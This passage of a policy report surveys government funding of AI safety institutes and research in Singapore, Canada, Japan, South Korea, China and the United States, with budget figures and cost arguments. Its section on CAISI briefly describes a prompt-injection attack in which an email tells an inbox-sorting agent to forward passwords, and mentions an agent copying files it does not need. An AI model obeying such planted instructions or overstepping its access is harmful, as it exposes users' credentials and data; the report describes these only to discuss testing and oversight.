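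Being able to change models is also useful for safety. If the institute found a dangerous fault in a model, the armed forces could stop using it without losing the rest of the system. But every replacement needs testing, because a new model may fail in situations where the old one worked well. Neither contract is for safety research as such, although the Treasury included AI security, assurance and safe adoption among the problems the scheme's extra money should help solve.

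## Safety institutes and state funding in Canada and Asia since 2022

Canada, Singapore, Japan and South Korea have their own AI companies, but like Britain they depend on American developers for the most capable models. All four have set up safety institutes. Ministers usually mention protecting the public, but they also hope for trade, compatible standards or less dependence on foreign suppliers. China differs because it has strong developers and can order them to test their models.

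### Singapore's bid to be a trusted hub

In June 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared, Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, announced a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. According to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*, the state-run Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and National Research Foundation would invest S$50 million in "trust technologies". These include tools for protecting privacy and proving identity online. One such tool lets two banks check whether they share a suspicious customer without showing each other their customer lists.

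Teo gave a commercial reason, that she expected the global market for digital trust to grow exponentially, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Singapore cues S$50-million kitty for boosting digital trust capabilities*. The Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* lists growing the local industry among the centre's objectives and describes Singapore as a "trusted hub in the digital economy". Singapore's trade is worth about three times its national income, and many foreign firms do business there because they rely on its courts and officials. A company that wants to sell AI across Asia might test it there for the same reason, if customers elsewhere accept the results.

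In 2024 Singapore's government made the centre the country's safety institute. Singapore AISI now works with IMDA on policy, technical research and partnerships with other countries. The S$50 million covers five years from October 2022. Ministers committed it to privacy and digital identity before the institute existed, so counting the whole sum as AI safety funding would overstate Singapore's budget for that work. In January 2026 the government announced more than S$1 billion for public AI research up to 2030, but responsible AI is only one of the subjects.

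IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* also presents AI Verify, a framework and set of software tools for testing AI systems. IMDA launched it in 2022 and later released it as open source. A company tests its own system for fairness, robustness and explainability, answers questions about how it manages the system, and gets a report to show customers. AI Verify sets no pass mark and the seller does the testing, so a sceptical buyer learns less than from an independent audit. In 2025 Singapore ran a pilot that paired companies using AI with outside testers, which partly addresses the lack of independence.

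AI Verify helps with trade mainly by making standards compatible. In 2023 IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a document that matches each part of AI Verify with the corresponding part of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A firm that has completed one can use the document to see what it still has to do for the other.

### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to discuss priorities for safety research. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) divided technical work on general-purpose AI into assessment, development and control.

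Assessment means finding out how likely and how severe a harm is. Developers and regulators compare the results with thresholds at which they have to act, so imprecise measurement is expensive. Suppose a test measures how much a model helps with cyber attacks, and officials consider a model too dangerous to release if its true score is 60 or more. If the test can be wrong by 20 points, they have to hold back every model that scores 40 or more to be safe. If researchers cut the error to 5 points, models that score between 40 and 54 can go on sale. Song and colleagues therefore want research on measurement, and secure facilities where auditors can examine a model without being able to steal it.

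Development covers specifying what a system should do, designing it, and verifying that it meets the specification. Song and colleagues distinguish verification from validation, which is checking whether the specification was right. A chatbot that never discusses self-harm may meet its specification and still fail a user in crisis who needs a helpline number.

Control means monitoring a system after its release and intervening when something goes wrong, for example by cutting off an agent that starts copying files it does not need. It also includes monitoring interactions among many AI systems and preparing society for the changes they bring. Whether a measure belongs to control or development depends on what counts as the system. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons is control if the system is the language model alone, but part of development if the system includes the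 filter.

The argument for this funding is again partly about encouraging adoption. Song and colleagues say that a trusted ecosystem helps people "embrace AI with confidence" and gives "maximal space for innovation" while avoiding a backlash. They also argue that rivals can share some safety research with little disadvantage to themselves, as Boeing and Airbus do with aviation safety information. One of their examples is risk thresholds, because a developer gains little by keeping a good threshold secret. The argument for sharing is weaker for research that also improves the product, such as work on human feedback.

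Two of the eight planning committee members came from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Other contributors worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Few governments could have assembled that group in 2025, so the conference is good evidence that Singapore can act as a hub. The agreement was easier to reach than one on regulation would have been, because it excludes policy research, the contributors spoke only for themselves, and nobody promised any money.

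### Canada's institute and its grants

In April 2024 the Canadian government announced C$2.4 billion for AI. According to CIFAR's *Federal government announces support for AI priorities* (2024), C$2 billion was for computing, C$350 million for adoption and C$50 million, about 2 per cent of the total, for safety. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, coordinates the national AI strategy.

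The Canadian AI Safety Institute has a budget of C$50 million over five years. In the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), ministers cited disinformation, cyber attacks and election interference, and said that trust would help secure "Canada's AI advantage". The institute is an office in the innovation ministry, and others do most of its research. CIFAR funds projects that researchers propose, while the National Research Council, a federal research body, carries out projects for the government.

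CIFAR's share is C$27 million. Lowey (2025) reports in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the programme would begin with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, privacy and bias, rather than the possibility of far more intelligent AI threatening human survival. Nicolas Papernot, one of the programme's two directors, called safety "a prerequisite" for adopting AI.

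Ten projects received C$100,000 each in the first round. According to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*, they included a study by Yoshua Bengio of the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions and a tool to detect foreign interference. Larger grants followed in November 2025 for work on fake evidence in the courts and on models that treat speakers of minority dialects unfairly. Canada was therefore funding research on bias after the British institute had dropped the subject. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), there are also 13 projects at the National Research Council, on subjects such as deepfakes, robots and autonomous agents.

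The first ten grants cost C$1 million in total, the same amount Canada contributed to the British Alignment Project in July 2025. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said the partnership would help make AI systems "not only powerful but also reliable" (Government of Canada, 2025). BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* put the project's whole fund at C$29 million, of which Canada's contribution was about 3 per cent.

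Papernot also hoped that research could make audits cheaper for outsiders. With suitable cryptography, a developer could run an agreed test itself and prove, without revealing the model, that it had tested the one it sells. An official would only have to check the proof. This would suit an institute with a budget of about C$10 million a year, but developers would first have to agree to produce the proof or be required to by law. The institute has no regulatory powers, and Canada's proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament.

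### Sovereign computing, Cohere and LawZero

In June 2026 the Canadian government promised the institute another C$50 million. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) argues that AI's economic benefits come from adoption, and that people will adopt AI only if they trust it. It cites a survey that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI and 44th for training, and calls low trust and low literacy "the binding constraints". The government plans a certification scheme to help Canadians recognise trustworthy products, and is renewing its support for standards partly to help Canadian firms enter foreign markets.

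The claim about trust has the same problem in Canada as in Britain. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November budget, reports that the share of Canadian firms using AI rose from 6.1 per cent in 2024 to 19.2 per cent in 2026. The institute is unlikely to have caused much of that growth, because it awarded its first research grants only in June 2025. Distrust may still keep firms from using AI for important work, but it did not stop the share using it from tripling.

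Most of the money went to independence rather than safety:

| Recipient or purpose | Canadian commitment |
|---|---|
| Safety institute, 2024 | C$50m over five years |
| Safety institute, June 2026 | C$50m |
| Safety institute, cyber security research, December 2026 | C$2m |
| LawZero, a safety research organisation | C$150m |
| Computing for smaller firms, June 2026 | C$700m |
| Cohere, a developer of language models | up to C$1.6bn |
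| National computing capacity, 2024 | C$2bn |

The Canadian government wants computing that a foreign state cannot cut off, and it considers Cohere, a Toronto company that sells models to businesses and governments, a strategic asset. Some of the computing also helps safety researchers. Papernot told Lowey that the C$2 billion was "really just keeping us afloat", because academics need that capacity to do any research.

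LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, will receive more from Canada than the three sums for the institute combined, and Germany is adding €100 million. LawZero's main project, Scientist AI, is meant to explain and predict without having goals of its own. It could act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. Before the agent deleted a database, for instance, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. The agent is hard to trust because it may not be reliable in unfamiliar situations, and the estimate would have to be reliable in those same situations.

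Ministers justified this project mainly by sovereignty and industry. In LawZero's announcement (2026), Solomon cited "sovereign AI capacity", industry minister Mélanie Joly cited good jobs, and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, cited technological sovereignty. Canadian companies will supply the computing, and LawZero will open an office in Berlin. The governments thus had an industrial motive for funding research on one of the hardest problems in AI safety, which Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to neglect. Bengio made LawZero a non-profit to insulate it from commercial and political pressure, but it may now be exposed to such pressure because it depends on two governments that want a domestic alternative to American models.

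The government's ties to Cohere create a sharper conflict of interest. Cohere is the only developer that the innovation ministry names as a partner for safety research and testing, and the government has since become a shareholder. BetaKit's *Q&A* with Solomon reports that taxpayers should not expect to learn much more about the terms of the investment. If the institute found a serious fault in a Cohere model, publishing the finding could lower the value of the government's investment.

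Canada's latest grant to the institute had a more immediate cause, an apparent attack on an online system for export controls that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. The government disclosed it in late November 2026. Days later, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026), Solomon announced C$2 million for research on AI-enabled attacks, defences against them, and the security of AI agents.

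### Japan and South Korea

Japan founded its AI safety institute in early 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that supports the country's IT industry. *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus*, published that June by OMFIF, a think tank on central banking and economic policy, lists safety standards, research across government departments and foreign partnerships among the institute's tasks. The institute's budget was not public at the time. Its early publications included guides to evaluating and red teaming AI systems, which companies could apply to their own products.

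Japanese officials have worked to keep their AI rules compatible with those of other countries. As chair of the G7 in 2023, Japan led the Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Japan and the United States then compared Japan's guidelines for business with the American risk framework, much as Singapore had done with AI Verify. Japanese exporters benefit if one set of test records satisfies customers in several countries. The AI promotion law that parliament passed in 2025 contains no fines, so whether companies follow the institute's guidance depends mostly on whether they find it useful.

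South Korea's science ministry opened its AI safety institute in November 2024 at ETRI, a state-funded electronics research institute. Kim Myung-joo, the safety institute's first director, said it would help companies compete abroad by reducing risks that might hold them back, and would not regulate them. In 2025 the government chose five teams of Korean companies to develop "sovereign" general-purpose models. Like Canada, it is paying to build models at home as well as to test them.

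South Korea has gone further than Japan in making safety a legal duty. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, combines support for the industry with obligations for developers of the most powerful models. Large foreign providers must also appoint a representative in the country whom officials can question when a product fails.

### China: safety, development and control

Chinese planners have tied safety to economic growth since at least 2017. In its AI plan that year (translated by Graham Webster, Rogier Creemers and colleagues), the State Council set a target of a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030 and called for AI to develop in a "safe, reliable, and controllable" way. In 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told senior officials that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities,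 and urged self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software.

Two Chinese words make these statements hard to interpret. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so it can refer to keeping a robot from injuring someone or keeping a foreign agency out of a computer. *Kekong*, "controllable", can describe a system its operators can stop, but officials also use it for technology that foreigners cannot withhold. A project to make AI *anquan* and *kekong* could therefore be about alignment or about replacing American chips.

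In China, testing also serves political control. Under a 2024 technical document, companies that offer generative AI to the public have to check its output for discrimination, invasions of privacy, and content that undermines socialist values. Better methods for making a model obey a rule could help with all three.

State funders include the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which gives grants to universities, and the science ministry, which runs its own programmes. City governments support laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which both do safety research alongside work on more capable models. A complete list of grants with *anquan* in the title would miss some safety work, because a laboratory can pay for alignment research from its general budget. It would also include much that is only about computer security,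 because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

There is no reliable total for China's state spending on AI safety research, and even its spending on AI as a whole is uncertain. Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University used Chinese budget documents to estimate that the state spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, far less than some commentators had claimed. They did not give a separate figure for safety.

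China presented its counterpart to the safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, at the Paris summit in February 2025. The association is a network of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks. Its name pairs safety with development, as the 2017 plan did. Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, who studied its origins, concluded that its main function was to represent China in international discussions and that it was not set up to test models at home.

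### What a country gains from its own testers

For a country without a leading AI developer, the clearest gain from funding safety research is independent judgement. Its testers can examine any product on sale, and they can study a model without the developer's permission if its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are published. They can also look for problems that matter less to a company in California. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language with less training data. Canada contributed evaluations in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to joint tests led by Singapore and Britain.

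Evaluating models before release is harder to arrange. The Logic reported in 2024 that even the British institute struggled to get access at first. A smaller institute has less to offer a developer in return.

Testing institutes could plausibly help companies enter foreign markets, but this is unproven. Suppose a Korean company wants to sell a medical chatbot in Japan, Singapore and Canada, and each country requires a test that costs $200,000. If all three accept a single test done in Korea at the same price, the company saves $400,000. But they will accept it only if they trust Korean testers, and they need some expertise of their own to judge that. Testing institutes could provide this expertise and so make mutual recognition possible. Japan and Singapore, however, have so far mostly compared frameworks, and their work does not oblige anyone to accept a foreign test.

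Bargaining power is the weakest of the three gains. A government that finds a fault can refuse to buy the product, but the developer will care only if the contract is large or the country's other customers are likely to follow. The threat is also more credible if the government has an alternative supplier. Canada's investment in Cohere could provide one, but it would also make the state an interested party. A law such as South Korea's gives officials more leverage than a good test alone, although they need the test to know when to use the law.

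### Whether every country needs its own institute

Few people can test advanced models well, and national institutes compete for them with one another and with companies that pay more. If ten institutes each build the same test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, ten teams do the work of one. Developers also have to answer the same questions repeatedly, and each extra tester with early access increases the risk that a dangerous finding or the model itself will leak. On this view, Canada got better value from putting C$1 million into the Alignment Project than it would have from running a small alignment programme of its own.

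The main argument for duplication is that testers make mistakes. If three institutes each miss 30 per cent of serious faults and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 2.7 per cent. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, as with the separately written programs that Knight and Leveson compared. If the methods that all three institutes use cannot detect 20 per cent of faults, and each institute misses one in eight of the rest, each still misses 30 per cent overall, but together they miss about 20 per cent. A third institute that used the same free software as the other two would add almost nothing, while one with different methods might find some of the faults that the others cannot detect.

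Countries may also need their own testers because they cannot always rely on a partner's. A foreign institute could keep a finding secret for security reasons, face pressure not to embarrass a leading company in its own country, or change its priorities after an election. A country that had only paid into a common fund would then have no testers of its own to check.

The institutes have begun to divide the work. In their international network, which began in 2024 with ten members, Canada and Australia lead research on AI-generated content. Canada and Germany have also agreed to establish shared evaluation standards and benchmarks through a Sovereign Technology Alliance. Sharing the work saves money, but each country still needs a few people who can repeat an important test and understand the result. Canada's C$10 million a year is enough for that, but not for examining every major model in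 depth.

Solomon and Prime Minister Mark Carney also want to create an international Technology Stability Board, which might write common safety standards and assess advanced models. They would base it on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations about it. When reporters asked Solomon in December 2026 whether the new board would definitely be created, he said Canada was "working with our allies".

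## American civil funding since 2023

Most of the models that the British, Canadian and Asian institutes test come from American companies. The United States government could order those companies to cooperate and could afford far more safety research than any of its allies, but it has spent little outside defence. Two civil agencies took up the subject in 2023. The National Science Foundation (NSF) offered research grants, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, set up a testing institute. Both agencies started this work to protect people, but since 2025 officials have justified the institute mainly by national security and competition with China.

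### NSF's grants for safe learning systems

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* invited research proposals in February 2023. NSF said it created the programme because AI systems were growing quickly, gaining new abilities and entering settings where mistakes have serious consequences. Applicants had to work on problems such as keeping a system reliable in extreme events or noticing when it starts to behave abnormally. NSF did not want research that only made systems more accurate or efficient, and it ruled out projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on standard tasks. Ren and colleagues tried to make the same distinction a year later in *Safetywashing*.

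The first awards totalled $10.9 million, and NSF presented them as a way to make advances in AI "go hand in hand with user safety". The trade publication ExecutiveGov counted 11 projects, an average of just under $1 million each. One of the topics was distributional reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and learns which earn the highest reward on average. Suppose a warehouse robot can take a slow route that always scores 90, or a fast one that scores 100 in 99 cases out of 100 and −800 in the other, when it hits someone. The fast route averages 91, so the robot takes it. A distributional method estimates the whole range of outcomes, so engineers can program the robot to avoid any route with a 1 per cent chance of disaster. Another project combined camera-based perception with written specifications, the part of the problem that had held back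 formal verification.

As part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI, the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. NSF's stated concern was for users. The two funders could agree on the same projects despite having different dangers in mind, because a method for detecting abnormal behaviour is useful against both.

NSF set the last deadline for January 2024 and has since archived the call. The programme was always small beside the foundation's annual budget of about $9 billion. *Trust Issues*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy think tank, estimated how much of NSF's AI funding went to related subjects. Robustness received about 6 per cent a year, and interpretability and fairness about 2 per cent each. Privacy-preserving methods rose from 0.1 to about 5 per cent. FAS proposed that NSF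 create new programmes for neglected problems and consider trustworthiness in every AI grant application. The second proposal would cost almost nothing, but applicants could satisfy it with a paragraph stating good intentions unless reviewers knew enough to challenge them.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the Bletchley summit, and placed it inside NIST. NIST was acceptable to companies because it had long written standards with industry and had no power to punish anyone. In early 2024, NIST formed a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations to help develop tests and guidelines.

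In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, Wired reported that NIST had sent the consortium's members a revised research agreement. In the earlier version, NIST had listed AI safety, responsible AI and fairness among the skills it wanted from members, and had encouraged work to address discrimination by AI models based on race, gender, age or wealth. NIST removed all of this from the new version, along with work on tracing the origin of digital content. It asked researchers to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also asked one group to develop testing tools that would strengthen America's global position in AI.

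These instructions had less direct force than a funder's because NIST had no grants to withdraw. Under agreements of this kind, a federal laboratory may contribute staff and equipment but not money. A university group studying discrimination with its own funds could continue, though its work was less likely to end up in federal guidelines. Researchers may also have taken the new wording as a hint about what other agencies would fund.

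Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), published the same month, defended the institute on commercial grounds, arguing that rushing untrustworthy models to market would "scare away individual and institutional customers". The administration kept the institute but changed its purpose. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign models for hidden weaknesses. CAISI was also to represent American interests abroad against regulation the administration considered burdensome.

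CAISI's evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published that September, is a good example of work under the new mandate. CAISI tested whether attackers could hijack AI agents, for example by sending an email with instructions for an agent sorting the user's inbox to forward all passwords to a stranger. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. This finding is a useful warning for customers and good publicity for American exporters, whom the Commerce Department exists to promote.

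CAISI also looked for faults in American products. In September 2025, OpenAI disclosed that CAISI's staff had found an attack that took over ChatGPT Agent about half the time, and that the company had fixed the problem within a working day. The public learned of this fault from OpenAI after the repair, whereas CAISI had published the DeepSeek results itself. Telling a cooperative developer first is normal in computer security, but outsiders would also need to see CAISI's less flattering findings about American models to judge whether it treats both countries' products alike.

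### A budget of $15 million

In 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the Action Plan and Lutnick had assigned to it. CAISI had about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress for the 2026 fiscal year and the rest from half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The loan covered only 2025 and 2026, so CAISI's regular budget was closer to $10 million.

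IFP's estimate consists mostly of salaries. It allows about $350,000 for each employee, including overheads, and divides the main tasks as follows:

| Task | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6m |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7m |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2m |
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5m |
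| Management, support staff, computing, contracts and other overheads | up to $32m |

At that rate, $24.6 million pays for about 70 people, while CAISI's whole budget would pay for about 43 and leave nothing for computers. IFP set computing at 8 per cent of staff and overhead costs, or less than $6 million. That may be too low, because agents can now work on one task for many hours and a tester has to run each task repeatedly to get a reliable result. IFP says some areas could usefully employ far more staff than it estimated, because nobody yet knows how to test reliably for hidden backdoors.

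IFP, a think tank that wants a bigger CAISI, has reason to define the tasks broadly, but its figure is close to the £66 million (nearly $90 million) that Britain planned to spend on its own institute in 2025/26. IFP also estimated that a limited version would cost $26 million. That version could run basic tests for the most serious risks, but it could not take part in DARPA's research or organise hackathons, both of which the Action Plan recommends. The plan's recommendations are not legally binding on agencies.

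The president asked Congress for $27 million for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. The money would raise the base budget to $11 million and add $16 million for rapid tests of leading models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of progress in the United States and abroad. The request nearly matches the cost of IFP's limited version. The administration prepared it before Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, two models that could carry out large cyberattacks with little human help. According to IFP, the White House then hastily put together a task force, and the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks later.

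IFP suggested several ways to increase CAISI's funding. NIST could reallocate money without waiting for Congress, since its laboratories share an account of about $1.1 billion, of which roughly 70 per cent is flexible. Raising CAISI's funding to $84 million would take about 9 per cent of the flexible part, leaving less for other measurement research. Congress could also pass a bill to create a NIST Foundation, which would let companies and philanthropists support the agency's work and could fund fellowships more quickly than a government department can. Gifts from AI developers would carry a risk of donor influence, so IFP's proposal to keep the core work publicly funded is important.

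The administration has also turned to voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, but it could increase demand for safety research, because an auditor needs reliable tests, most of which do not exist yet. CAISI is the obvious body to develop them, and IFP's largest item is for this work.

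### Would an accident cost America its lead?

While NSF's first call was still under way, Jason Matheny, then president of the RAND Corporation and a former head of the intelligence agencies' research arm, gave the House science committee an economic reason for safety research. In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), he warned that a major accident in the United States "could dissolve our lead", as nuclear accidents had set back acceptance of nuclear power. He also thought safety could set the American AI industry apart from its competitors, as he said it had for early aviation, cars and medicines.

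The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 shows how a failure at one company can hurt a whole industry. Every reactor owner faced new requirements and a more suspicious public afterward. But the nuclear industry was already in trouble. American utilities had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s because construction costs had soared and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. AI companies in 2026, by contrast, have fast-growing sales, and customers who already rely on a product may put up with a disaster that would have stopped them from adopting it.

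Whether America would lose its lead after an AI accident also depends on how other countries react. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, voters turned against nuclear power in countries that had no part in either accident. If an American AI disaster frightened customers everywhere, Chinese developers would lose sales too, and America might keep its lead in a smaller market. Its lead would shrink only if foreign governments and customers blamed American systems in particular, or if Congress responded with restrictions that rivals did not face.

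Aviation is the best of Matheny's three examples of safety as a selling point. In the 1920s, aircraft makers and airlines asked for federal rules because crashes were driving passengers away. The car industry is a weaker example. American manufacturers had dominated the world market for decades before the first federal car safety standards in the late 1960s. They lost much of their share afterwards, mainly for reasons unrelated to the standards. Standards may have saved many lives without determining who led the market. The European version of this argument also lacks market evidence.

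Matheny wanted the government to fund ambitious projects that companies were unlikely to finish alone, including general methods for testing a system before release, ways to design agents that keep to a set of values in every situation, and controls built into AI chips. He also recommended prizes, because the government pays only for results and small firms can compete without writing long applications. But with prizes, researchers bear the cost of failure. A company can spread that risk over many projects, but a university group with no money for computers cannot enter, so prizes work best alongside grants.

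Matheny's proposals went beyond research. He wanted developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and to check for dangers before both training and release. President Biden adopted that reporting threshold in an executive order four months later, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Matheny's request for adequate funding for NIST's work on AI standards was less controversial, but it too remains largely unmet.

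Later proposals used similar reasoning. Egan's (2025) report for the defence think tank CNAS put the economic purpose in its title, *Managing AI Risks to Drive American Leadership*. FAS's *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* called for faster research into finding and fixing the flaws that let attackers manipulate advanced models or cause the models to invent facts. FAS cited polling in which only 32 per cent of Americans trusted AI, and expected low trust to delay valuable uses. The poll alone does not measure how many uses people are giving up, and the British and Canadian figures suggest that adoption can grow quickly while trust stays low.

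The New Lines Institute (2026), another Washington think tank, made the largest of these proposals, asking for $1.5 billion over five years for systems that combine machine learning with explicit rules. European researchers had already tried this approach in TAILOR. The institute argued that the most versatile forms of machine learning were not becoming reliable enough for the most sensitive uses. The programme would cost $300 million a year, 20 times CAISI's budget. Explicit rules suit only some tasks, so a government would do better to let several methods compete for that money.

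### Resilience in a long race

In July 2026, RAND's Brian Jackson made a new version of the competitiveness argument in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026). He argued that the first country to build very advanced AI would receive the benefits over many years rather than all at once, and that accidents, misuse and social disruption would reduce them. Jackson expected accidents to be routine, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that small failures in complex systems with closely dependent parts can combine in ways nobody foresees, whatever safety devices engineers add. A country that coped better with such accidents could therefore gain more from AI in the long run than the country that built it first.

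Jackson described four scenarios, in which the worldwide costs of AI incidents range from much less than the benefits to much more. In his illustrations of the middle two, a hypothetical runner-up that starts late but has costs 5 per cent lower than the winner's eventually comes out ahead.

How long this takes depends heavily on how close the costs are to the benefits. Say that AI brings each country benefits of *b* a year, that accidents cost the winner *c* a year, and that the runner-up starts *d* years later with costs of 0.95*c*. After *t* years the winner has gained (*b* − *c*)*t*, and the runner-up has gained (*b* − 0.95*c*)(*t* − *d*). The runner-up draws level when

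*t* = *d*(*b* − 0.95*c*) / 0.05*c*.

With benefits of 100 a year and a delay of five years, the runner-up catches up after about 16 years if accidents cost the winner 90 a year, 105 years if they cost 50, and about 900 years if they cost 10. When costs exceed benefits, the runner-up makes a profit only if they do so by no more than about 5 per cent. At costs of 110, both countries lose money, though the runner-up loses less. A small advantage in resilience therefore decides the race only if accidents cancel out nearly all the benefits of AI. A larger advantage would matter at lower costs too. If the runner-up could cut its costs by 20 per cent instead of 5, it would catch up in 30 years even with costs of 50.

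Jackson acknowledges his simplifications, including the assumption that costs never change. He also points out that late starters may avoid the enormous debts of the companies that raced to be first and can learn from others' mistakes, both of which would shorten the wait. But a leader can learn too, and might use its early profits to improve its own safety.

According to the paper, neither the American Action Plan nor China's main AI strategies treat the ability to manage AI risk in general as a source of national advantage. The paper makes much the same claim about Europe, which is true of the AI Act's legal text but overlooks the politicians who promoted trustworthy AI as a competitive advantage.

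Even a government that accepted Jackson's argument might not pay for more research on AI models. He thinks resilience depends less on how companies develop a model than on how people use it and what surrounds it. He compares AI incidents to fires, which spread less when there are firebreaks and firefighters ready to respond. A bank that can disconnect a faulty agent and restore yesterday's records is more resilient, even if it understands the model no better. A government seeking competitive advantage might also want to keep its best methods secret. That could backfire in Jackson's worse scenarios, where accidents spread across borders, so a country benefits when its rivals have fewer.

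Several philanthropic donors helped pay for the paper through gifts to RAND. They include Good Ventures (NSF's other partner in the 2023 programme) and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. The funding does show that people whose first concern is catastrophic risk also support work on the competitive case for safety.

### When a research programme breaks even

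In October 2025, RAND published a report on what would have to be true for measures against AI risks to be worth their cost. In March 2026, it followed this with a study that uses break-even analysis to examine whether a major national investment in trustworthy AI research could be justified under different assumptions about the risks, benefits and costs of AI.

Break-even analysis suits a problem where nobody can predict the result. An ordinary cost-benefit study would need an estimate of how much the research will reduce harm. A break-even study instead calculates how much the research must reduce harm to cover its cost. If a programme costs *C* and the expected losses without it are *L*, it breaks even when it cuts those losses by the fraction *C*/*L*. A $10 billion programme set against expected losses of $100 billion therefore has to prevent a tenth of them. Officials can then ask experts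 whether a tenth is plausible, which is easier than asking for an exact forecast.

The expected loss is itself a product of two guesses, the probability of a disaster and the damage it would do. The following invented figures keep the damage at $2 trillion and change only the probability:

| Chance of a $2 trillion disaster | Expected loss | Reduction needed to recover $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
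| 10% | $200bn | 5% |
| 5% | $100bn | 10% |
| 1% | $20bn | 50% |
| 0.4% | $8bn | more than 100%, so it cannot pay |

Experts disagree about such probabilities by far more than the range in the table. The damage is no easier to estimate, because the largest disasters have no precedent. The government controls only the cost of the research. The effect of the research is also a guess, and it depends on whether developers use the results.

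Other assumptions also change the threshold. If half of the losses would fall on other countries, a government that counts only losses to its own citizens needs a reduction of 20 per cent instead of 10. If the losses lie ten years ahead and the Treasury discounts the future at 3 per cent a year, $100 billion is worth about $74 billion today and the threshold rises from 10 to 13.4 per cent. If the research also let hospitals adopt useful systems earlier, and that benefit was worth $4 billion, the research would need to prevent only 6 per cent of the losses.

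The method has two weaknesses. First, almost any programme passes if someone assumes a large enough catastrophe. With expected losses of $10 trillion, $10 billion of research has to reduce the danger by only 0.1 per cent, and no experiment could show whether it had done so. Second, a programme can pass even if it is too large. Suppose that, with expected losses of $100 billion, the first $2 billion of research prevents 8 per cent of them and the other $8 billion prevents a further 4 per cent. The whole programme costs $10 billion and saves $12 billion, so it passes. But the last $8 billion saves only $4 billion, so the government should have spent only the first $2 billion.

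Despite these doubts, the calculation is a useful check on actual budgets. IFP's full version of CAISI would cost $84 million a year, so it would pay for itself by preventing one $840 million incident every ten years.

### Does public money displace private research?

A programme prevents less harm than its budget suggests if companies respond by doing less safety research themselves. Suppose a leading developer was about to spend $5 million on a method for detecting hijacked agents, and NIST publishes one for free. If the developer spends the $5 million on a faster model instead, its product is no safer than it would have been, although smaller firms and foreign regulators can also use the method. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* argues that even firms that invest heavily in AI spend too little on research from society's point of view, which makes such cuts less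 likely but does not rule them out.

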